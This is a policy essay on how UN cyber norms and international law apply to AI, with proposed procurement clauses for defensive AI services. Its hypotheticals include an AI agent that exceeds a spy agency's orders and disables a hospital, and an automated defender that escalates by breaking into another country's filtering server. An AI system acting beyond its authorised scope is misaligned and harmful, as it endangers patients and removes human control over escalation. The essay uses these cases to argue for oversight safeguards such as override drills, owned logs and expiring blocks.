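In 2026 the UN's Global Mechanism replaced a temporary working group as the permanent forum for cyber norms. It meets in plenary every year and has two thematic groups, one on specific security problems and one on helping countries build their defences. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7–11 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that decisions need consensus, so any state can veto them. A single state can also exclude an outside organisation without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants, many of them network operators and researchers with direct knowledge of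 attacks.

AI came up throughout the Global Mechanism's first full session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July. China asked for new norms on AI's effect on cybersecurity, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software. Türkiye suggested voluntary norms for developing and deploying powerful models, limits on access to their most sensitive capabilities, and a structured way to share information about AI-enabled incidents. Switzerland, however, saw no need for new norms because it considered the existing ones broad enough to cover AI, according to the same transcript. Estonia said the Mechanism should discuss how attackers use AI, but was not the place to negotiate rules for AI itself.

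Many other speakers, including the EU and the Pacific island states, wanted to carry out the 11 existing norms before writing more. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel opposed detailed text on AI in the previous working group because they considered it outside the group's mandate. A new AI norm therefore looks unlikely soon, but states could more easily agree on how the existing norms apply to AI.

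Brazil thinks the norms have lasted because they describe actions rather than technologies. That is a good defence of the prohibitions, but a weaker one where a norm depends on what a state knew or intended.

### Four norms that AI makes harder to apply

**Use of territory.** Switzerland told the session that attackers often route their traffic through rented servers and hijacked home devices in other countries. The governments of those countries may know nothing until a victim complains. South Africa holds that a state must act once somebody notifies it. That may be soon enough for a slow intrusion, but OpenAI's models took about one action every ten seconds against Hugging Face. If officials took a day to pass on the complaint, an attacker working at that pace would take about 8,600 more actions in the meantime.

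States also disagree about whether this duty, known as due diligence, is law or only a norm. Japan considers it binding, while Britain has said state practice does not yet support such a rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats it as binding. The manual extends the duty to attacks a state should have known about, but does not require states to monitor all traffic.

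An AI provider may see an attack before any government does, but its knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. A government that required providers to report attacks could stop more attacks, but it could no longer claim not to know about them, which gives it a reason not to require reports. States could weaken that reason by agreeing that a government has met its duty for the first day if it promptly warns the victim and tells the provider to cut off the attacker.

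The norm on critical infrastructure covers activity that breaches a state's legal obligations and "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure "or otherwise impairs" its use. Suppose a spy agency tells an AI agent to copy documents from a ministry, and the agent shuts down a hospital that shares the ministry's network. The agency did not intend the damage, but the hospital's services were impaired. States could agree that the "otherwise impairs" clause applies even without intent, so that a government could not deploy a careless agent and stay within the norm.

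Emergency response teams often scan the internet for vulnerable machines so that they can warn the owners. An attacker's scan can look the same, and an automated defender may block both. Response teams could cryptographically sign their scans and warnings so that defenders can recognise them. The international norm on these teams forbids states from harming other countries' teams or using their own for attacks. Costa Rica also wants states to keep the teams separate from offensive intelligence and police work. That separation matters more if one AI tool can both find a flaw and exploit it.

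**Vulnerability reporting.** Under this norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information about remedies. It doesn't forbid governments to keep flaws secret for their own use, so an agency could stockpile thousands of AI-found flaws while its government encouraged others to disclose theirs. Italy told the session that states should also give good-faith researchers clear legal safeguards. Other governments can check that part of the norm fairly easily because laws are public.

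### When is a state responsible for its agent?

A state breaks international law if an act legally counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. Those rules do not mention AI, so the answers below are inferred from the ones on officials and contractors.

| Who ran the AI agent | Is the act legally the state's? |
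|---|---|
| A military or intelligence unit | Yes |
| The same unit, but the agent went beyond its orders | Probably, because a state answers even for officials who exceed their authority |
| A company that the state instructed or controlled for that operation | Yes, but less clearly if the agent strayed outside the operation |
| A private power company defending itself | Normally not, though the state may have to stop the harm once it knows |
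| Criminals acting for themselves | No, with the same possible duty to stop the harm |

In November 2025 the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held a workshop on AI in military cyber operations. Some participants argued that AI changes the degree of such operations but not their kind, since the possible effects stay the same. They also argued that existing law is generally sufficient. Others thought the technology was changing too quickly to be sure. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) concludes that AI makes no qualitative difference that would stop existing law from applying.

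Yazdinejad and colleagues are more worried, arguing that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent. This goes too far as a general claim about state responsibility, because the Commission's rules contain no general requirement of intent. A government that chose to deploy an agent therefore cannot escape responsibility just because no official chose the agent's last step.

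Their objection is stronger for rules that do refer to a person's state of mind. In war, for example, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Workshop participants warned that the effects of malware that can rewrite its own code are harder to foresee, and that current tests cannot remove much of this uncertainty. They also noted that commanders with less time can take fewer precautions. It may sometimes be reasonable to rely on an AI's output without checking it, but a commander may also skip the check out of habit.

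Harm can also be hard to foresee in one operation but likely over a campaign, as with a testing tool that rarely goes out of scope. An agent with a 2% chance of disabling a hospital on each use has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent uses. States should therefore judge the decision to deploy an agent by the harm expected over all its planned uses.

The law of war also leaves open which cyber operations count as attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the law professor Rain Liivoja sets out four positions with some support, each broader than the last. The table applies each position to a hospital.

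| Effect of the operation | Injury or physical damage | Parts also need replacing | System also stops working | Data also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ventilator fails and a patient dies | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Corrupted controllers need replacing | Disputed | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| The booking system is down for a day | No | No | Attack | Attack |
| Patient records vanish but all systems run | No | No | No | Attack |

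The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed unanimously only that a cyber operation counts as an attack if it causes injury or physical damage. Most of them would also count an operation that makes it necessary to replace parts, and a minority would have gone further. Several states now hold that data can be protected too. Hospitals have special protection in war, so an operation against one may be unlawful even if it is not an attack.

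A military lawyer can settle such questions for each operation, but states that deploy agents that select their own targets must build the answers into the agents' limits in advance. Those states will have to choose a position, even if they prefer not to publish it. Liivoja considers treaty reform unrealistic for now and expects the law to develop through operational guidance, national laws and published legal positions. The EU said in July that more than 100 states had already published positions on international law in cyberspace, alone or as part of a group.

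At the same session, Switzerland spoke for 33 states that want the Mechanism to work through realistic scenarios, including attacks on hospitals. The UN transcript lists state responsibility and due diligence among the topics they proposed. An AI agent that exceeds its orders would make a good test case.

### Who was behind the attack?

Technical investigators attribute an attack by looking for habits, such as reused code, favourite servers, language mistakes and working hours. Common AI tools can make all of these less distinctive. Two groups that use the same model may produce similar code, the model writes fluently in many languages, and an agent can work at any hour.

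Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. Finding a coding habit that appears in 80% of the group's operations and 10% of everyone else's would raise that chance to 67%. If shared AI tools changed those rates to 50% and 40%, the same discovery would raise the chance only to 24%. The rates are invented to illustrate how a clue becomes less useful as it becomes common.

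Governments also use intercepted messages, informants and payment records to attribute cyberattacks, and AI affects these sources less. Attribution may therefore shift from evidence that outsiders can check to evidence that only a few intelligence agencies hold. Cuba complained in July that states already use false, politically motivated attributions to justify hostile acts. That complaint is harder to answer when the evidence is secret.

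AI providers' records could fill part of the gap. They may show who paid for an account, when its users were active and what they told the model to do. If an agent damaged a hospital, these records might show whether its operator had told it to do so or it had acted outside its instructions. That difference matters for any rule that depends on intent.

AI providers' records miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and they can be misleading because an attacker can steal an account or write instructions in another country's language. Beijing would also have little reason to trust an American company's report of a Chinese operation, especially one without technical details. Providers could preserve the records and let response teams from several countries examine them in confidence. The teams could then publish what they agreed on and how certain they were, without exposing innocent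 customers.

### A hospital between two defenders

Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that automatic blocking or rerouting may affect another country before anyone there hears about it. In the UN transcript, the International Committee of the Red Cross raises a similar concern about "uncontrolled escalation". The invented case below shows how such escalation could happen without either government wanting it.

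| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Criminals attack a power company in country A from a hijacked server in country B |
| 09:00:02 | A's government-run defence system blocks the server and the 4,095 addresses next to it |
| 09:00:05 | A hospital in B that uses some of those addresses loses access to its patient records, which are stored in A |
| 09:00:40 | B's system sees a foreign government cutting off a hospital, classifies this as an attack and blocks A's government networks |
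| 09:01:00 | The two countries' response teams can no longer email each other, and A's system extends its block to all of B's government networks |
| 09:01:30 | B's system breaks into A's filtering server and switches off the filter |
| 09:10:00 | Duty officers in both countries read their first alerts |

Until 09:01:30, each state has only refused traffic on its own networks, so probably neither has broken international law. The norm on critical infrastructure does not clearly protect the hospital either, because it covers only conduct that breaches a legal obligation.

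B might defend its break-in as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. But A had not broken the law, and B would normally have to ask A to stop first. A state that takes countermeasures by mistake is responsible for them. B could also plead necessity if patients were in grave danger and it had no other way to help them, but that plea would fail if the hospital had a backup connection.

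The break-in is the least likely step today, because operators still limit automated defenders tightly. The first block needs only ordinary tools.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

| Measure | Effect in the scenario | What other states could verify |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves any effect outside the state's own networks | Prevents B's break-in, but may miss A's first block | Very little, because approval records are secret and officials could write them afterwards |
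| Contact lines between governments | Help from about 09:10, if they do not depend on the blocked networks | Whether somebody answers an unannounced test call |
| Shared logs | Help to settle afterwards what happened | That nobody has changed a log since its hash was shared, but not that it is complete |
| Digital marks on protected targets | Spare the hospital if A's system looks for them before it blocks | Whether systems respect the marks in joint exercises |
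| Blocks that expire unless a person renews them | Restore the connection after a few minutes | How long each block lasts, which is visible from outside |

A rule on human approval must define what counts as an outside effect. A's system acted only on its own network and had no information that a hospital was using the neighbouring addresses. The rule could let a system block a single attacking address at once but require approval to block a wider foreign range. That would have protected the hospital. It would also help attackers who switch addresses quickly, so the rule could let the system block a small number of extra addresses before it needs human approval.

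Contact lines have unusually broad support. NAIIS, a Russian information-security association, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Russia wants to improve the UN's directory of national contact points. Russia also proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, which could test the directory. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the EU called for early use of the confidence-building measures that states have already agreed on.

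Even a contact who answered the phone at once would be too late to prevent the first exchange. A's system could send B's a signed message as soon as it blocked the addresses, stating that the block was defensive, what had triggered it and when it would end. B's system could then switch the hospital to its backup connection instead of retaliating. Because an attacker might steal the signing key, a system should treat such a message only as a reason to wait, never as a reason to lower its defences.

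The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem to mark medical systems that the law of war protects. NATO's cyber defence centre tested one version in an exercise in 2025. Liivoja explains that a military must be able to look for the emblem without revealing itself, and that the owner of a marked system must be able to switch it off when it creates a risk. Only medical units that the law of war recognises may display the emblem, so it would not cover every hospital or aid organisation. It could have protected the hospital in B only if A's system had checked all 4,096 addresses first.

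A state can adopt expiring blocks without trusting anyone. Other countries can see from outside whether the traffic returns, and no government has to reveal its logs. If the criminals are still active after ten minutes, the system can block their server again without blocking neighbouring ones. This measure deserves to come first, although it does not stop a deliberate attack.

### Smaller agreements and poor records

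Some governments have acted in smaller groups. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools such as spyware. In 2025, more than 20 governments backed its voluntary code of practice, which asks states to regulate the trade and to use such tools lawfully and under supervision. This approach fits general AI models badly because their developers do not sell them as hacking tools, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who uses it.

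The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security addresses the problem more directly. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Brazil told the UN session that separate processes among like-minded countries lose reach and legitimacy, and wants their work brought into the Global Mechanism. That concern is reasonable, because an automated block can affect a country that had no say in the rules. But a small group can include the companies that hold the useful records, which any one state can exclude from the Mechanism. The signatories of the Paris Call could start by agreeing to alert a victim's national response team within 24 hours,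 even if the victim's country has not signed.

States' records on the existing norms give little reason to expect that more promises will be enough. In December 2015, months after the expert group, which included Russia, agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In July 2026 Britain blamed Russian intelligence for a failed attack on Poland's energy system that could have left up to 500,000 people without power. The *EU Statement* (2026), issued by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also accuses Russia of using companies, activists and criminals as deniable proxies. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of cyber operations against its critical infrastructure. The UN has no body that regularly investigates such accusations, so a government risks little by denying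 them.

Russia and Cuba want a binding treaty. Ukraine replied that Russia has violated the UN Charter, which is also binding. A treaty would still give states more recourse, because they may take countermeasures against a breach of law but not against a breach of a voluntary norm. But it would also give an automated system like B's more grounds to retaliate, so any treaty should require a person to decide on countermeasures.

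Vanuatu asked the session how anyone can know whether states are meeting their commitments. The EU and Canada have published accounts of how they carry out the norms, but these mostly describe laws, agencies and procedures. They could add how many foreign requests for help they received, how many they acted on within a day, and how often their contact points answered test calls. These figures would not cover secret operations, but other governments could compare them with their own records of requests sent.

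## What could procurement standards require?

A buyer can give a supplier a new duty by writing it into the next contract, whereas a new cyber norm requires consensus among states. How much a buyer can require depends on its bargaining power, and few buyers have as much as the US government.

### What buyers can use today

Until January 2026, companies that sold software to US agencies had to sign a form attesting that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office then made the form optional. Its director argued in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) that the old policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still use the form, and they may also require a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components. The administration had already retracted an order to write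 the form into federal purchasing rules, according to *Software De-Simplified* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

The government has added requirements for AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, issued a clause on language models that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause is policy for now, and formal rulemaking will follow. The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's standard contract. It would usually cover a defensive tool built on a language model, but it mainly protects government data and controls how the model behaves, so it adds little protection against automated attackers.

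In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. Phase 2 would have required many contractors to have a certificate from an outside assessor from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon kept self-assessments and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The outside assessments were still on hold at the end of August (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*).

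The suspension also affects AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to write security requirements for contractors that develop or host AI for it, covering dangers such as tampering and theft. These requirements were to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, which the Pentagon has partly suspended. Congress was still working on the next annual defence bill in early December.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is the only one of these instruments designed to cover both automated attackers and defensive AI. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attacks that use AI. The profile is voluntary guidance. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and *Policy Pulse* said in May that a fuller one was expected later in 2026. A buyer can use the profile as a checklist, but a contract that only required a supplier to "follow the profile" would be hard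 to enforce.

Europe's Cyber Resilience Act will make many contract terms a legal minimum. Its reporting duty already applies, and its product duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, products must ship with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Manufacturers must fix flaws "without delay" and provide free security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also test their products regularly, keep a component list and run a channel for reporting flaws. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

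The Act leaves some gaps for buyers. It sets no time limit for "without delay", and it doesn't require manufacturers to give customers the component list. A product that went on sale before December 2027 has to meet the product duties only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially. A European buyer who signs a five-year contract in early 2027 should therefore write the duties into the contract.

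| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Covers automated attackers? | Covers defensive AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US secure-software form | Optional since January | No | No |
| GSA's AI clause | Mandatory for new contracts since 19 October | Hardly | Yes, if the tool uses a language model and handles government data |
| CMMC | Self-assessment; outside certification suspended in July | Only through general security controls | No |
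| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law; relies partly on CMMC | Attacks on AI systems | Only how contractors secure the AI |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary and unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September; product duties from December 2027 | Only through general duties | As a product, but with no rules on its automated decisions |

A contract can also extend to suppliers a rule that otherwise binds only the buyer. CISA has told agencies to check that their contracts let them meet its new patching deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, which calls those deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

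### Has buying power improved security before?

A large customer can get its suppliers to seek a certificate. Redspin, a company that assesses contractors for CMMC, surveyed defence suppliers after the suspension. Most already had certification or were still working towards it, and their security spending had largely stayed the same, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Some had probably paid for most of the work already, and others may have expected the requirement to return. The survey does not show that these efforts led to fewer suppliers being broken into.

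When the Pentagon suspended outside certification, it kept self-assessment, which has a poor record. Defence contracts had required 110 security controls since the end of 2017, but in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying them consistently. One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, and an outside consultant later scored it at −142. The company took almost a year to correct its score, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

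*Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in two August surveys, defence contractors had become more confident about meeting the requirements while their evidence lagged. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which ran the surveys, both sell help with compliance, so they benefit from such a result.

Evidence from Britain is more encouraging. Since 2014 its government has required some suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate covering five basic kinds of control, including prompt software updates. The government says that organisations with those controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful companies are more likely to get certified, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the certificate. The wealth manager St. James's Place is a better comparison because it required all of its more than 2,000 partner firms to get certified.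 It reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. That is one company's own figure, without a control group, but it suggests that a buyer can improve security by requiring a few basic measures and having somebody check them.

GSA's AI clause is too new to have produced such evidence. The earlier schemes suggest that buyers should rely on tests they can run or watch, and treat a supplier's signed statement as weak evidence.

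### Clauses for ordinary software

The numbers below are illustrative starting points. A buyer with a simple, low-risk product could relax most of them.

| Clause | Measurable test | Evidence to deliver | Remedy for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | The supplier releases a fix within 30 days of receiving a valid report of a serious flaw | Report and release dates for every serious flaw, slowest first | A credit for each late fix; the buyer may leave after three in a year |
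| Emergency mitigation | Customers get usable protective instructions within 24 hours of credible evidence of an attack | The instructions and their side effects; timings from a yearly surprise drill | The buyer may disconnect the product and stop paying until it has instructions |
| AI-assisted testing | Before each major release, the supplier's search finds at least eight of ten flaws that an outsider planted | The model, computing budget and code covered; the number of serious findings still open | The buyer may refuse the release and keep getting fixes for the old version |
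| Component list | The supplier says within four hours which of its products contain a named component | A machine-readable list with each release, which the buyer compares with a scan | A corrected list within five days; after a second failure, an outside inventory at the supplier's cost |
| Reporting channel | Somebody answers an unannounced test report within three business days | The disclosure policy, including a safe harbour; yearly response times | The buyer may send reports to a national coordinator |
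| Open-source dependencies | The supplier can build and release a patched copy of a chosen component within ten days | The critical components, who can repair each, and what the supplier contributes | The supplier pays somebody to maintain the component, or replaces it |

The 30-day limit matches the deadline that Anthropic will apply from January before it publishes serious flaws. Some repairs take longer, as PHP's did, so the supplier should get an extension if it provides a mitigation that the buyer has tested and accepted.

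The size of the credit for a late fix matters less than the number of customers who can claim it. Suppose a customer pays $500,000 a year and gets 5% back, or $25,000, when a fix is late. If fixing the flaw on time would cost the supplier an extra $200,000, paying that one credit is cheaper. If nine such customers have the same clause, the credits total $225,000, and fixing the flaw on time is cheaper. Buyers therefore have a good reason to share standard wording.

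Checking the findings of an AI-assisted search takes far more work than running it, so the buyer should not reward a long list of them. Severity ratings are also a poor guide to which findings matter because, as Rapid7 points out, they can miss attacks that chain several lesser flaws together. The supplier should have to break any chain that leads from an outsider's access to control of the system, even if each flaw in it has a low rating.

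The planted flaws only test whether the search works. A search that finds 60% of such flaws would still pass the eight-out-of-ten test about one time in six, so the outsider should plant different flaws before each major release. Until fixes exist, the buyer should receive only the number of open findings, so that it does not build a collection of unfixed flaws.

A component list helps only if it matches the software that is running. For cloud platforms, Vought's memo advises agencies to ask for a list of the components in the live production environment, which may differ from those in the installation package. The four-hour test checks whether the supplier can search its lists.

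A channel for reporting security problems is the cheapest requirement to meet, but some large companies still lack one. In a May issue, *Policy Pulse* summarised an article by the journalist Zack Whittaker about organisations without a security contact, including Home Depot, where people who had found a problem had to go through the press.

The open-source clause applies to the supplier, which chose the component and earns money from a product that contains it, because a contract with the supplier cannot oblige unpaid maintainers to do anything. The supplier needs someone who can repair the component if the maintainers are busy, and should offer them the repair to avoid maintaining a separate copy. Paying the maintainers is often cheaper. If 1,000 suppliers rely on a project that needs one more engineer at $150,000 a year, each supplier's share is $150. This money is hard to collect because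 each supplier benefits even if only the others pay. A contract clause partly solves this by making a contribution a condition of sale.

### Clauses for defensive AI

An automated defender can cause an outage within seconds, and a refund months later does not help the people who lost a service. If a tool fails a test, the first remedy should therefore be to reduce what it is allowed to do, with refunds and termination second.

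| Clause | Measurable test | Evidence to deliver | Remedy for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | Controls outside the model block every forbidden action in a test environment | A dated list of permitted and forbidden actions, with test results | The tool may only advise until it passes |
| Logs the buyer owns | A record of every test action reaches the buyer's own storage within a minute, and the supplier cannot alter it there | Raw records in a documented format, with regular hashes | The tool loses the power to take any action that it failed to record |
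| Override and rollback | The buyer's staff stop the tool and undo its actions within agreed times, at night as well as by day | Times from every drill, including the failures | The tool loses the affected power until a repeat drill succeeds |
| Model changes | The new version does no worse than the old on the buyer's own cases | Notice of what changed, and at least 30 days with both versions | The buyer may refuse the change, or leave without penalty if the old version retires |
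| Adversarial testing | Testers with agreed access cannot make the tool cause an outage | The number of runs and failures, and the access that each failure needed | The supplier limits the action and pays for a new test |
| Loss of the model | Fixed playbooks take over within five minutes of a surprise disconnection | The drill record, and test results for a second model | Fees stop, and the buyer may take its rules and logs to another supplier |

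Kang and colleagues would suspend a tool's authority to act whenever a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long. They would also bar suppliers from marketing a tool that only gives advice as having "full autonomy" or "zero false positives", and require them to state the limits within which their claims hold. A buyer can get the same effect by making the supplier's sales claims part of the contract.

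GSA's clause is a useful model for some of these terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) examines it from a private buyer's point of view. Under the clause, a supplier that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The supplier must also report a change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it, so the notice can arrive after the change has already affected the buyer. For a tool that can disconnect computers, the buyer should get the notice before the change. If a security emergency forces an immediate switch, the tool should only advise until it has passed the buyer's tests again.

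The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users. Zava recommends trying this during a pilot, because a demonstration model may behave differently from the service the business will use. The pilot should also check the logs. The clause requires the supplier to provide a summary of the agent's steps, but only those the system records, so the contract should name the fields the system must record, including the model version and the alert that triggered each action.

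When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the supplier to securely delete the government's data, including backups and any model weights adapted to the customer, and to document the deletion. This protects privacy but could destroy evidence of an earlier mistake. The buyer should check its own copy of the logs before it lets the supplier delete anything.

A model can also become unavailable through no fault of the supplier. Early in 2026 the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as part of a dispute that is the background to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A supplier whose product relied solely on an Anthropic model could have lost its federal customers at once. A model developer can also close an account because it suspects misuse. Security companies are particularly at risk of this because their normal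 work resembles an attack.

A second model from another closed provider helps only if the same event does not remove both. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the supplier has already downloaded. But the open-weight models that the AI Security Institute found closest to the leading closed ones come from Chinese companies, which is a problem for US government suppliers. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause relaxes its rules on foreign control for models that publish their code and training data, but not for those that publish only their weights. Fixed playbooks are less flexible, but they are a better emergency fallback because they need no outside model and their behaviour is easier to test.

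### A hospital buys an automated response service

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 office computers, 400 workstations on its wards and 1,200 connected medical devices. It buys a service that uses another company's closed model to watch the network and respond to attacks. The hospital and all the thresholds below are invented for illustration.

The contract limits the service by zone. The service may isolate up to 30 office computers at a time, for 30 minutes each unless a person renews the isolation. It may isolate one workstation on a ward if another on that ward is working, and it must alert the nurse in charge. It may never disconnect a medical device. If it detects signs of tampering with an infusion pump, it alerts the hospital's clinical engineers, who can replace the pump before they unplug it.

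| What the hospital measures | Illustrative threshold | If the service misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isolations when it replays 200 past cases | No more than 4 (2%) | The service only advises on isolations |
| Time for the on-call analyst to halt it | Under 2 minutes in 95% of drills, half of them at night or on weekends | Ward workstations need approval again |
| Time to restore a connection | 10 minutes for an office computer, 2 for a ward workstation | The service loses that action until it passes a new drill |
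| Actions with a complete record | All of them | The supplier investigates within 24 hours, and that type of action stops |
| Attempts to disconnect a medical device | None that gets past the controls | The service halts at once |
| Loss of the model provider | Playbooks run within 5 minutes; a second model passes all tests within 30 days | The hospital may leave without penalty |
| Serious flaws in the service itself | Mitigation within 24 hours; the supplier installs the fix within 3 days of its release | A credit of 10% of the monthly fee |

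The hospital cannot check everything before it signs the contract. Good evidence that the override is reliable would take 59 drills without a failure, or about a year at five drills a month. The hospital should therefore give the service its powers in stages. The service could spend two months in shadow mode, then act on office computers, and act on the wards only after a year of drills without a failure.

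The cap on isolations prevents a mass outage, but it also slows the response to a large attack. If ransomware reached 80 office computers at two in the morning, the service could isolate 30 and would have to call the analyst about the other 50. Even if the analyst answered within 90 seconds, the hospital might lose some more files. The hospital could raise the cap once it had learned from the replays and the first months of operation how often the service is wrong.

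The clause on model changes would probably be the first to matter. Zava describes a real case in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. GSA's clause gives a supplier that depends on another company's model five business days to pass on such a notice. The hospital would hear by 7 October, with 54 days left. That is enough for a 30-day comparison if the successor is already available, but the clause requires only best efforts to provide it.

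Suppose the old model wrongly isolates a computer in 2 of the 200 replayed cases and the new one does so in 9, or 4.5%, so the new model fails. The supplier adjusts the model's instructions, and on the next attempt it makes 3 mistakes and passes. The supplier may have just tuned it to those 200 cases, so the hospital should keep some cases that the supplier never sees. By chance, a model that is wrong exactly 2% of the time would fail this test 37% of the time, and one that is wrong 4% of the time would pass about 10% of the time. A larger set of cases would reduce both errors, and hospitals could pool theirs if they removed patients' details first.

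If no new version passes by 30 November, the service can only advise, and fixed playbooks protect the office computers. The hospital may then want to leave, and GSA's clause is a poor model for that exit. Will reports that when a contract is terminated for the supplier's fault, the clause caps the supplier's liability for the cost of shutting a system down at 25% of the affected order. If removing the service cost $250,000 on a $400,000 order, the hospital could recover at most $100,000 and would pay the other $150,000 itself, even though the supplier had broken the contract. A private buyer should negotiate a higher cap or hold back part of the fee until the end.

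A European hospital could not rely on the Cyber Resilience Act to fill the gaps. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own law. It would probably cover the program the supplier installs on the hospital's computers and the cloud software it depends on, but not the work of analysts who watch the alerts. None of the Act's product duties sets a time limit for stopping an automated action.

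### Can small suppliers afford it?

Testing costs roughly the same whatever the supplier's size. If it costs $60,000 a year, that is 6% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.06% for one that earns $100 million. The Pentagon suspended outside certification after complaints about this kind of burden on small contractors, according to *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, asked GSA to phase in its AI clause and lighten the compliance work. An industry group quoted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) said the final version could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

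The concern is real, even though these groups represent companies that would pay for compliance. If only large suppliers can bid, buyers have less choice and depend more on a few products. The best response is to vary the requirements by risk. A supplier of meeting-room software could provide only a component list and a reporting channel. The full set of clauses should apply only to products that attackers can reach from the internet or that can act on live systems on their own.

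Dropping a common standard does not necessarily help small suppliers either. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the end of the mandatory software form to create more uncertainty for sellers, because each agency can now ask for something different. If 20 agencies each sent a supplier a questionnaire that took 40 hours, the supplier would spend 800 hours on them. Buyers could all accept the same test report if it stated the product version and configuration. They could also pay for the extra tests they want, since suppliers will include the cost in the price anyway.

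Notices of model changes could also become a burden. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an analysis of the March draft of the clause, warned that small firms might struggle to send these notices when their vendors update often. To limit the work, the supplier could automatically run the buyer's test cases on every new version and send a full notice only if the results changed or the tool gained a new capability.

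### What if the supplier doesn't control the model?

According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), most federal contractors integrate or use AI models that other companies build. They cannot control these models, so they cannot promise that a model will never change. GSA accepted part of this argument, which is why its final clause asks for "reasonable" or "best" efforts in several places.

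Such wording is too weak for the things a supplier controls, though it is fair for the rest. An integrator decides which actions its tool can take, where the logs go, whether to have a fixed playbook and whether to test a second model, so the buyer can insist on firm promises about all of these. Only the model provider can keep an old version running for longer, and a single hospital has little chance of negotiating that. A national health service or a group of banks might negotiate a minimum notice period directly with the provider, which its members' suppliers could then rely on.

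A hospital that buys its email filter, alert system and response service from three companies could still lose the AI features of all three on the same day if they all use the same model. Buyers should ask each supplier which model it uses, and keep at least one important defence that works without any of those models.

### How soon will the standards be out of date?

GSA published its first draft on 6 March 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October, 227 days later. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in less time than that, four to seven months, even though GSA had avoided the slower formal process. A benchmark score makes an especially poor requirement because it can go out of date so quickly. Rapid7 cites a set of cybersecurity tasks on which AI agents' success rate rose from 15% to 93% in a year, so a product that had withstood an agent from the start of that year might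 not have withstood one from the end.

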